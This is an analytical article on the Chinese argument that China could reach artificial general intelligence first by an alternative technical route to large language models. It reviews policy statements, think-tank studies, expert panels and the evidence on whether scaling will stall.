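# "Overtaking on the curve": the argument that China could reach artificial general intelligence first by another route

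## What the phrase means and what it is applied to

"Overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车, *wandao chaoche*) is a Chinese motor-racing expression for passing a stronger rival when conditions change. Chinese officials, economists and business writers apply it to industries in which China started late. In artificial intelligence (AI), it refers to the argument that large language models, on which American companies lead, will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that China could get there first by a different technical route. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

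On a straight, the car with the stronger engine stays in front. Every car has to brake for a bend, where the driver's line and timing matter more relative to engine power, so the order can change. Kyle Chan, who writes on Chinese industrial policy, applies the idea to economics in a comment accompanying *Why China Is Winning the Chip War*, from the newsletter Sinification. He says a big shift in an industry can let players who were behind surge ahead. He also thinks observers focus too readily on one measure of progress, such as scores on language-model tests, when a follower may find an entirely new dimension in which to compete.

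That last idea is closer to a second expression, "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车, *huandao chaoche*). On the curve, both drivers may still be using the same technology, and the follower gains from a disturbance. A driver who changes lanes adopts a different technology, which makes some or all of the leader's skill in the old one less useful. An article from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, first published in *China Daily* in August 2026, describes catching up as narrowing the gap on the same track, and changing lanes as building a new technological path with its own products and industrial system. Strictly speaking, the argument about AGI is about changing lanes, even when writers call it overtaking on the curve.

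Chinese authors do not distinguish between "overtaking on the curve" and "changing lanes to overtake". In 2025, two papers in successive monthly issues of *Studies in Science of Science* discussed the Chinese car industry. *我国产业“换道超车”实现程度测度研究* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2025) used patents to measure how far the industry had changed lanes. *如何破解“卡脖子”技术难题* (Yang Fei, 2025) credited the industry's electric cars with overtaking on the curve. A reader therefore has to tell from context whether an author means a better version of the leader's technology or a replacement for it.

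### The slogan in Chinese policy

Xi Jinping argued for a change of course before he used the racing phrase in his best-known speech on internet technology. A municipal science office gathered his remarks in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023). In March 2013 he told scientists that China had grown for three decades on the results of the last industrial revolution, mostly with foreign technology, and that continuing to do so would widen the gap and lock the country into low-end production. That August he asked the science ministry for an "asymmetric" strategy that played to China's strengths, especially in core technologies where it could not catch up even by 2050. In September he compared the coming technological revolution to a sporting contest that moves to a new ground, and said that anyone who stays on the old one drops out of the game.

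In April 2016, Xi (2016) told internet executives, officials and researchers in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* that depending on foreign core technology was like building a house on another person's foundation, and called for overtaking "in a number of areas and aspects". The Chinese text, *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, has the driving metaphor, 弯道超车, in quotation marks. The English translation has "overtaking on a twisting road", so a search for the slogan's usual English form will miss it. Xi then listed three kinds of core technology: basic and general-purpose technology, asymmetric or "trump card" technology, and frontier or disruptive technology. He said China stood on the same starting line as other countries in these areas.

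Xi still considered basic research necessary for overtaking on the bend. In the same speech he traced the problem of core technology to basic research, without which he said applied technology would be water without a source, and complained that heavy spending had so far had little visible effect. He also described two camps. One wanted to shut the door and start afresh, arguing that followers never catch up, while the other wanted to build on the work of foreign giants. He judged each partly right but too absolute. The most pointed reaction collected by Kankanews (2016) came from Xiao Xinguang, chief architect at the security company Antiy, who welcomed the speech but cautioned that a driver who overtakes on a bend has to find the right place to do it.

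The following year the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to a companion goal in the plan, a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势). The study interprets this as an expectation that AI will help produce better AI, so that the leader's advantage keeps growing. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a follower's hope of overtaking, because a chance that comes late may be of no use if the lead keeps growing. Chinese military writers have also applied "overtaking on the curve" to AI since 2017.

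Sharper criticism of shortcuts came in 2018, after the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American components. In an article on the lessons of the affair in *Science & Technology Review*, the computer scientist Li Guojie (2018), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that trial and error in use, accumulated experience and a healthy ecosystem of suppliers and users matter as much as mastery of core technology. A latecomer can acquire these only by spending time in the market, which the promise of a quick pass leaves out. Liu Yadong, editor-in-chief of the official *Science and Technology Daily*, criticized the self-congratulation. As China Policy's *Don't believe the hype* recounts, Liu held that Chinese science and technology lagged much further behind than propaganda suggested, and his remarks set off a fierce dispute. Li and Liu were objecting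 to impatience and boasting in general, so neither should be counted as an opponent of a new route in AI.

The same gap can also be an argument for leapfrogging. The columnist Tom Holland responded to the stir over Liu's remarks in *China isn't playing tech catch up*. He argued that Beijing knew it was too far behind to win the existing race for intellectual property and was preparing to dominate newer fields instead, including AI and aerospace.

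DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019) reports an assessment of Chinese AI that Gao Wen, another member of the Academy of Engineering, presented in May 2019. He saw four advantages: strong policy support, ample data, many settings in which to apply the technology, and a large pool of promising young people. He also saw weaknesses in basic theory and original algorithms, core components, open-source platforms and top-level talent. These weaknesses cast doubt on the idea that Chinese researchers were level with their rivals in the new field. They are a problem for anyone who expects China to change lanes in AI, because a new technical route depends first of all on basic theory and original algorithms.

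The economist Justin Yifu Lin was more hopeful. In remarks that Xinmin Weekly (2023) reported that March, he distinguished two advantages. The first is that a latecomer can import technology, absorb it and improve on it. The second applies to new energy, big data, AI and the life sciences, where Lin thought China and the rich countries had started level. He thought China's large workforce, home market and complete supply chains gave it a chance to change lanes that postwar Germany and Japan never had. He was speaking a few months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it hard to accept that China started level in language models. The strengths he named are also those of a manufacturing power, and would more obviously help China make robots than discover a new principle of machine intelligence.

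Lin's pattern fits electric cars best, and they are the standard success story. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, spoke in 2022 of seizing the lane-changing opportunity in electric drive, according to the trade site Laoyaoba. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), economists at Peking University, generalise from the case in *中国新能源汽车何以实现换道超车*, treating "lane-changing" industries as a type with its own regularities. Yang is more cautious about applying the lesson to other industries. He attributes the success of electric cars to far-sighted industrial policy, market competition and a very large home market, and finds that semiconductors lack these conditions.

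Writers now count AI itself among the successes. *Changing the lanes to overtake* (Mai, 2025) presents the manoeuvre as a Chinese development strategy and uses AI as a case, alongside electric vehicles and commercial drones. The CKGSB article includes the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because they publish their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned, so customers can run and adapt the models themselves. Many leading American companies instead sell access to closed systems. Publishing the weights changes how companies distribute AI and earn money from it, but the models are still large language models, so their success is not evidence that another route leads to AGI.

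### Large language models, scaling and the American lead

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning, because these help it predict the text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Many models also learn from images.

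Scaling means improving such a model by using more data, more parameters and more computation. It appeals to companies because prediction error falls smoothly as all three grow together, so a developer can test small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before paying to train it. But lower prediction error is not the same as general intelligence, and people who expect a "stall" believe that at some point further scaling will stop bringing AGI closer.

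China took up this method early and on a large scale. Hannas and colleagues found in 2022 that computation-heavy approaches received most of the money and attention in China, as they did elsewhere. In 2021 the search company Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory launched ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters. The e-commerce group Alibaba announced a model with a trillion parameters that June and one with ten trillion five months later. These figures did not make Alibaba the world leader, because a model's performance depends on more than its number of parameters, and models use their parameters in different ways.

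People who say that the United States leads on this route usually point to three advantages. The first is chips. Large-scale training needs many thousands of specialised chips, the most widely used of which are designed by the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts the sale of the best ones to China. The second is money, because American companies can raise far more of it for data centres. The third is that the laboratories that have led most often, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. These advantages reinforce one another, because a better model attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more computation. In the racing metaphor they are engine power, which matters most on a straight. The size of the American lead is a separate question, and CKGSB already describes the performance of Chinese models as approaching that of the leading American ones.

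### What 通用人工智能 means

The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is less definite than the English. In "artificial general intelligence", the word "general" describes the intelligence, and readers tend to think of the human kind. The Chinese word order is "general artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* is also an everyday word for things that serve many purposes, so the term can mean any AI not limited to one job. A company that promises 通用人工智能 may mean a machine equal to a person or a product that handles many tasks.

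Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded in 2022 that the Chinese term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might equal human intelligence, fall short of it, or exceed it in some areas. They preferred to translate it as "general AI". Two of them, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, later gave a different account in an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*. They said their team had studied thousands of documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. In their view, both countries were pursuing the same goal. They also traced the two terms to a common source. Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept.

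The later judgement is based on more reading, and an author who adds "AGI" in parentheses plainly has the English concept in mind. But that doesn't settle what the term means when an author adds nothing. When Alibaba introduced its trillion-parameter model, it spoke of 通用性的人工智能, literally "AI of a general character", and the English version in the 2022 study reads "AGI". The company was describing a large model with, in its own words, "nascent cognitive and creative abilities", but an English reader could think it was announcing that it was building a machine with human-level intelligence. A Chinese statement about 通用人工智能 therefore counts as a statement about human-level AI only if the speaker defines the term that way, compares the machine with people, or ties it to the English concept. Otherwise, "general-purpose AI" is the safer translation.

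### The other routes

Three alternatives to large language models figure in the overtaking argument, and researchers often combine them with one another or with language models.

- Cognitive AI starts from a cognitive architecture, a designed structure of perception, memory, reasoning and goals, where a language model's developers leave such abilities to emerge from training.
- Brain-inspired AI (类脑智能) imitates features of biological nervous systems, for instance in spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold.
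- Embodied AI (具身智能) perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body and learns from the results.

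## The argument step by step, and who makes it

For China to reach AGI first by one of these routes, four premises all have to hold:

1. Scaling stalls short of AGI.
2. Another route reaches it.
3. The change of route cancels the leader's advantage.
4. China is ahead on the new route, or quicker to take it.

Most people who make the argument concentrate on the stall and say little about the other premises, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. If scaling goes all the way to AGI, the country with the most computing power will probably get there first, and work on other routes will come too late to matter. (A faster route could win even without a stall, but that would be a different and bolder argument.) If scaling stalls and nothing else works either, nobody reaches AGI. China might then catch up on language models, since a rival that has stopped advancing is easier to catch,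 but that would fall short of the overtaking in the slogan.

Even if another route works, it may still need vast numbers of chips or include a large language model, and American laboratories would then keep much of their lead. If the new route erased that lead entirely, an American or British group could still be first unless China had a head start or moved faster.

### Putting numbers on it

The conclusion needs all four premises, so its probability is the product of four chances: that there is a stall, that another route reaches AGI given a stall, that the change cancels the American advantage given both, and that China is better placed given all three. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has offered them as an estimate.

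| | Doubtful throughout | Fairly confident throughout | Certain of a stall, doubtful about the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling stalls | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Another route reaches AGI | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The change cancels the leader's advantage | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| China is ahead or quicker | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **China overtakes this way** | **3%** | **24%** | **10%** |

If someone gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, they should give the conclusion only about a one in four chance. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, each premise would need a chance of about 84%. The right-hand column is the most important for understanding the Chinese debate, because it shows that a scientist can be certain that language models will fail and still give overtaking only a one in ten chance.

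The premises are not independent, so each figure after the first has to assume that the earlier premises hold. For instance, if scaling stalled because extra computation had stopped helping, an advantage in chips would probably lose much of its value too. Guessing each probability separately and multiplying the guesses could therefore give too low a result. The product also covers only the chance that China wins by another route. A Chinese laboratory might instead reach AGI first with a better language model.

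### A prediction, a possibility and a hedge

Some people conclude from these premises that China *will* overtake, which requires every premise to be highly likely. Others conclude only that it *could*, which requires that no premise be almost certainly false. This weaker claim is hard to refute, but without a probability attached it gives a government little to act on.

The hedge is a recommendation to fund other routes in case scaling stalls. It depends only on scaling stalling and an alternative working, which together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, in the doubtful column. If spending now determines whether a country is ready for the change, it is worthwhile as long as being ready is worth more than about eight times the amount spent. This calculation doesn't depend on China being better placed, so Washington can use the same reasoning as Beijing.

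Chinese policy statements mostly take this form. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. Of the five items on the technology of general AI, four concern large models, and only the last calls for "exploring new paths", including brain-inspired and embodied intelligence. Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in March 2024 that China should explore general AI in multiple ways. Neither statement proposes giving up on large models or predicts who will win. A commentary on the website China-US Focus applies the same thinking to the United States, warning that it has concentrated on one technical path and would have less room to adjust if a bottleneck appeared there.

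### Those who say China could or will overtake

Among prominent Chinese scientists, Zhu Songchun comes closest to making the whole argument. He is dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he founded because he believed that language models trained on big data are a dead end. In January 2025 he told Economic View, an online outlet run by the state agency China News Service, that China was "fully capable of seizing the initiative in the era of general AI" (Yuan, 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). He advised Chinese researchers to stop taking direction from foreign narratives and to follow the principle 你打你的、我打我的, literally "you fight your way, I fight mine", which the published translation renders as "you do you, and I'll do me".

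That is close to the idea of changing lanes, but the English translation of the interview contains neither racing phrase, and Zhu gives no date or odds. He is confident that China is able to take the lead, but this is a claim about what is possible. The translators chose "general purpose AI" for 通用人工智能, but Zhu wants a system that finds its own tasks and acts on its own values, and he tests for it with a standard modelled on the development of human infants, so he means something comparable to a person.

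Zhu's reasons for thinking China well placed are less convincing than his case against language models. He cites its complete industrial system, as well as its large population and many uses for AI, which supply massive amounts of training data. But plentiful data would help developers of language models at least as much as Zhu, whose own method is "small data, big tasks". BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), which reproduces an article from the journal *Science*, has a similar problem. It calls the cheap and capable chatbot that DeepSeek released in January 2025 good news for Zhu, who doubts the reigning paradigm. But DeepSeek succeeded on the existing route, which suggested that this route needed less computation than people had thought.

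*China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a commentary published in English by the Chinese business-news group Caixin in May 2026, goes further than Zhu did. It opens by claiming that the brute-force era of AI is hitting a wall, then says that leading academics and companies are quietly abandoning scaling for a new paradigm that "could define China's second growth curve in the global AI race". A "second growth curve" is business jargon for whatever keeps an enterprise growing after its first success levels off, and is unrelated to the curve in the racing slogan.

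The opening says "could", but the headline promises a strategy to win. The machine-written digest that Caixin prints with the commentary goes further and forecasts AGI in 2030, of a kind unlike current models, with Shanghai start-ups in the lead. It presents language models as the first curve and the architecture from Zhu's institute as China's second. The commentary also promotes a Shanghai incubator that the institute helped to launch in August 2025, and draws on its general manager, so the forecast comes from people with companies to promote. Its foreign examples weaken the claim that China is quicker to move. One is David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, who raised $1.1 billion for a company that relies on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, instead of human data.

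### The Georgetown analysts

The main contributor to the argument in English is William Hannas, a former CIA expert on Chinese open sources who is now lead analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their 2025 study of Chinese criticism, Hannas and colleagues say that American companies have staked almost everything on language models, while China also pursues other routes with state backing. They conclude that this difference "may give China an advantage in the race to achieve GAI" (general AI). One of their headings, "Managing a China First-Mover Advantage", sounds as though the advantage already exists, but they claim less in the text below it.

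They support the possibility by comparing it to solar panels. Early in this century the Chinese government decided to lead in photovoltaics, and China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels. They suggest that a strategic decision to invest in other routes to general AI may repeat that success. But solar cells already worked when China began making them in bulk. The case is good evidence that Chinese industry can make a known product better and cheaper, but much weaker evidence that Chinese laboratories can find a route to AGI that nobody has yet shown to exist.

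Their survey of research papers also needs careful reading. The team searched for work on both general AI and language models and found 78 papers with mainly Chinese authors. They discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 of the rest as examples of research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general. Some of the 24 describe other routes, such as spiking neural networks, but others are about making language models work better, through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompts. One of these was co-written by Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, two of China's main developers of language models. The list shows that Chinese researchers know the weaknesses of these models, as researchers elsewhere do, but not how many of them have chosen a different route.

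The Georgetown team recommends that Washington hedge by replacing what it calls a "monoculture" of language-model research with support for several approaches, and by watching Chinese work more closely. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeat the advice in *China's Embodied AI* at the end of that year, but caution that embodiment by itself will not automatically lead to AGI. They add that it is hard to tell how much of the Chinese research will speed up AGI and how much will simply produce more useful robots.

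Hannas is blunter in interviews. He told The Washington Times (2025) that adding parameters will not produce human-level AI, that it will take extra modules and eventually a body, and that "China gets this". He estimated that 30% to 40% of the Chinese government's spending on AGI might go to alternatives, but said nobody knows the exact figures. He based the estimate on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents, so it is a rough guide to the money because items differ in size.

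Headlines have turned this into a stronger claim. Newsweek profiled the team's report on AI development in Wuhan under a title suggesting that China's next-level AI might overtake the United States. In the remark CSET chose to quote from the profile, Hannas says that billions more for data centres will not be enough and that "competing approaches are needed". He is arguing for American funding, and a reader can agree with him while thinking that China will probably lose.

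Another analyst's account, ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes an embodied route under the label "AGI with Chinese Characteristics". The article also treats it as reasonable to predict that the United States, which is ahead in using AI to automate AI research, will soon widen its lead rapidly.

### Critics of language models who make no claim about overtaking

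Much of the evidence for a Chinese challenge consists of scientists' statements about other subjects. Hannas and colleagues quote about a dozen of these scientists on the limits of language models, and none of them mentions passing the United States in the quoted passages.

They also disagree about the models. Zhu says that making them larger cannot lead to general AI. Shen Xiangyang, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, is nearly as negative. He endorses a view he credits to the American critic Gary Marcus, that the current technical route will never bring real intelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants to follow the structure of the brain because he thinks only that will produce AI that is truly meaningful and beneficial to people. His reason concerns what kind of AI is worth having and does not involve a rival country.

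A larger group wants to add to language models. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects scaling to keep working but thinks general AI will require combining large models with brain-inspired and embodied systems. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, would combine large models with models of the physical world. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, quoted in the later study by Hannas and colleagues, says that a language model can serve as the brain of a robot. This seriously complicates the overtaking argument, because if the successor to the language model contains one, the companies that build the best language models keep much of their advantage.

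Official praise for embodied AI can sound more competitive. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has called it a "strategic high ground" and the only way for AI to develop sustainably. But in the passages quoted, he does not say that China will get there first.

Tang Jie is easy to misclassify. The Georgetown study lists him among the scientists sceptical that language models will reach general AI by themselves, and he believes that human-level AI must be embodied. But he also says scaling "still has a long way to go", and he founded a company that builds large language models. In January 2026 he told an audience in Beijing that the gap with the United States might still be growing.

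### What the January 2026 panel said

The discussion took place at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held on 10 January. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives it in English. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four panellists how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years, and what China would need to go from follower to leader. His question did not mention AGI or alternatives to language models.

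Only Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a number, 20%, which he called already very optimistic. He estimated that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation, while Chinese laboratories use most of theirs to meet delivery commitments. He saw some hope in this shortage of computing power, because a team with too few chips has to fit its algorithms and hardware to each other, and might one day design a model and a chip together. Alibaba's chip team approached him about this in 2021. They needed to know what models would look like three years later, and he replied that he did not know whether he would still be at the company by then. He regrets not pushing them to go ahead.

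Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who previously worked at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high". He said that once someone has discovered a method, China replicates it very quickly and often does better in particular areas, as it did with electric cars. He named three obstacles: the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, a home market where businesses are reluctant to pay for software, and a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. Chinese teams could work out pretraining within months because others had shown it was possible, but people asked to explore long-term memory or continual learning don't know whether it can be done. He said the core issue China still has to solve may be whether it can lead a new paradigm.

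So the most optimistic panellist was optimistic about fast following. Changing lanes requires committing to a method before anyone has proved it, an ability he found in short supply.

The other two gave no odds. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology recalled that the internet also began in the United States and that China caught up with products such as WeChat. He was more hopeful about consumer applications than business ones. Tang acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, and placed his hopes in younger researchers who take risks, a better environment for them, and persistence. He also felt sure that 2026 would bring a new paradigm, perhaps in memory or continual learning, because the gains from scaling were becoming expensive and universities at last had chips to experiment with. He hoped his own team would find it, "but it might not".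 He said Zhipu would probably keep scaling in the meantime, which is hard to reconcile with Caixin's description, four months later, of an industry quietly abandoning scaling.

Press reports made the panel sound more pessimistic and more unanimous than it was. The introduction to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) says that several core figures put China's chance of leading the next paradigm at no more than 20%. In the article's transcript, only one person gives a figure, in reply to a question about the leading company. The introduction also speaks of an "opportunity window for overtaking" if the returns to scaling diminish. Tang had talked about diminishing returns and Lin about the inventiveness of the poor, but Wallstreetcn combined their remarks under that heading. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* lowered Lin's estimate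 to "less than 20 percent".

Lin's 20% estimate covers every way a Chinese company might lead within five years, including catching up by building better language models, so his odds for a company that wins by changing route must be lower. He could give higher odds only to a winner that is not a company, such as Zhu's institute.

### Other Chinese doubts

Some Chinese specialists reject the premise that progress on language models will stall. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a panel held in Beijing in March 2024. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told the panel that people who expected the language-model route to hit its limits soon were not real practitioners. He also cautioned his colleagues against assuming that China would catch up again because it had done so with internet applications. "This time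 may be really different," he said, because a general system can wipe out the specialised products built around it, as ChatGPT had done to translation software. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, agreed that nobody had yet seen the limits of scaling. He called large models an important way to AGI, but said that some aspects of human intelligence might be beyond them.

Others doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the national "AI plus" plan of August 2025 never mentions AGI. Its targets concern adoption, with intelligent terminals and AI agents to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Analysts at CSET answer that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI, and that its state-sponsored work on AGI includes large models like DeepSeek's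 as well as brain-inspired and embodied systems.

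## Will scaling large language models stop short of AGI?

The Chinese criticisms of language models behind the overtaking argument mostly date from 2023 to early 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the usual example of what such models could do. The critics objected to the models' lack of contact with the physical world, weak reasoning, forgetting, confident mistakes and cost. These were real weaknesses, but the first premise also requires that scaling cannot remove them, and most of the critics did not claim that.

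### Grounding in the physical world

Zhu Songchun's institute published the most developed version of the objection that language models have no contact with the world. *Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat signals that perfectly imitate ordinary life. Putnam held that such a brain could speak fluently about vats without grasping what the word means, because nothing connects its words to real vats. The paper argues that a language model is in the same position because it learns only which words go with which other words. It concludes that real knowledge comes from acting on objects, by repeated trial and error.

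Ma and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two GPT-4 sessions talked to each other, starting from the line "It is hot today". Within a few exchanges the two were thanking each other over and over, which the researchers took as a sign that ungrounded language ends up repeating itself. The test is weak because neither session had a task or anything to find out, and developers train chatbots to be polite, so the loop may have had more to do with that training than with a lack of grounding.

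Scientists who want to add to large models rather than abandon them share a milder form of this worry. Hannas and colleagues report that Tang Jie believes human-level AI needs a body, and that Zhang Yaqin thinks language models cannot truly understand the physical world. Huang Tiejun says that language models' abilities emerge from static data, whereas general AI would also have to process input from several senses in real time.

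### Reasoning

Zhu also says that language models lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Causal reasoning means working out what produces an effect and what would happen if something changed, whereas a purely statistical learner detects only that two things tend to occur together. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, similarly criticizes language models' logic.

*Brain in a Vat* gathers evidence on how well large language models handle logic and mathematics. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, but only about 23% on mathematics questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Ma and colleagues suspected that it was relying on memorised material, since it did best on examinations with plenty of published material to learn from. When they gave it a problem from the 2022 International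 Mathematical Olympiad, it found the right function, but they judged its proof completely wrong.

The most informative experiment they describe is by Tang Xiaojuan, Zhu and others, who gave GPT-4 logic problems in two versions, one in ordinary words and one that replaced the words with arbitrary symbols but kept the same logic. A system that reasoned purely from logical form should have done equally well on both. With worked examples to follow, GPT-4 got 91% of the deduction problems right in words but only 68% in symbols, and guessing would have got about half of them right. On induction, or inferring a general rule from cases, its score fell from 54% to 9%.

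So GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, relied heavily on associations between familiar words. This was a serious weakness, but the finding could not show whether further training would remove it.

### Forgetting, hallucination and cost

Zheng also lists "catastrophic forgetting" as a flaw. A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so training it on new material can overwrite what it learned before. This makes it hard for a model to keep learning on the job, as an employee does. Zheng adds that language models cannot detect their own errors or identify the causes.

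Plausible false statements of this kind are called hallucinations. Hannas and colleagues attribute them to the basic design of neural networks, which fill the gaps between the examples they have seen and do not store facts separately. They compare attempts to fix the problem to whack-a-mole, and cite studies in which more complex models were more likely to give wrong answers.

Zheng and Zhang both complain about cost. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology*, Li Guojie (2025) puts the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, and points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts. He also reports a forecast that developers would use up the existing high-quality text by 2026. Developers could train models on text written by other models, but Li wonders whether that might end like feeding cattle the ground-up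 bones of other cattle, which caused mad cow disease.

Li still calls large models a historic breakthrough. In the heading of his section on scaling, he writes only that the scaling law "may" have hit a ceiling. He compares it with Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on each chip. People have announced the end of Moore's law for years, he says, but some company has always found a way to extend it. He thinks scaling could also continue for several years, although progress in any single direction eventually ends. He says computers modelled on the brain are too far off to help researchers who are in a hurry to reach AGI.

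High costs are not necessarily a reason to change route either. In *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) put Huawei's Ascend 910 chip at 280 trillion operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for Nvidia's H100, and found China behind in data, algorithms and talent as well. They still described generative AI, which includes language models, as one of the important ways to reach AGI, and recommended more efficient chips, pooled data and specialised models. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, whose director, Xu Bo, wants models to learn from their surroundings and be modelled more closely on the brain.

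| Scientist | Main objections | View of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | No cognitive architecture; weak causal and mathematical reasoning | Rejects it as a way to general AI |
| Zheng Qinghua | Cost, forgetting, weak logic, unawareness of errors | Lists flaws without ruling it out |
| Tang Jie | No body | Expects it to go much further, without guaranteeing general AI |
| Zhang Yaqin | Inefficiency; no understanding of the physical world | Would combine large models with models of the physical world |
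| Huang Tiejun | Learning from static data | Expects it to keep working; would add other routes |
| Li Guojie | Cost; no theory of how the models work | Thinks it may be near a ceiling but could run for years |

Only Zhu clearly supports the first premise. But a developer could agree with him that adding parameters will not produce general AI and still expect to reach it by training a model of the same size differently.

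### How the Georgetown study chose its papers

To support these statements, Hannas and colleagues gathered 78 papers published in 2021 or later. They found 35 by searching their centre's own database and 43 by searching the web. The lead analyst discarded the off-topic papers, then a subject expert read the remaining 63 and highlighted the 24 examples.

The study does not classify the other 39 papers, so it does not measure how common the doubts are. The team also did not run the same search on American research, so the list is not evidence that Chinese scientists are more sceptical than American ones.

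The papers are also less independent of the quotations than they look, because many of them carry the quoted scientists' names. The team says that this adds authenticity to the scientists' public statements, and it is fair evidence of their sincerity. Zhu is a named author of six of the 24 papers, including *Brain in a Vat*. Together with Zeng Yi, Xu Bo, Zhang Yaqin and Tang Jie, he accounts for eleven. None of the papers is later than 2024, so they provide little evidence about the models that followed.

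### Mathematics since the criticisms

Mathematics is the clearest test, because it was one of the critics' main examples and a computer can check the answers. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a proof that passes Lean's check is correct, however it was produced.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic described in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) asking its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding bound on a related question.

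In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. Two Lean organisations certified it a day later, after running it through several independent checkers, according to a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the general approach. International Business Times's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

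This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models lack mathematical reasoning. It also counts against Li's remark that large models imitate existing knowledge and do not explore for new knowledge, since the model could not have copied a proof that did not yet exist. The proof came less than two years after Li's article, which also cited Terence Tao's prediction that AI would catch up with the best mathematicians within ten years.

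Chinese researchers are using AI in the same way. Vozpopuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* (2026) reports that two AI agents from a team led by Peking University, where Zhu is a dean, settled an open problem in algebra in April. The agents found a counterexample and turned it into a checked Lean proof in about 80 hours of running time.

This evidence refutes the broad version of the grounding objection, which holds that a system that has learned mainly from text cannot get beyond what the text contains. It does not refute the objection as it applies to physical work, because proving a theorem does not require a body.

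### Software and other work

METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success.

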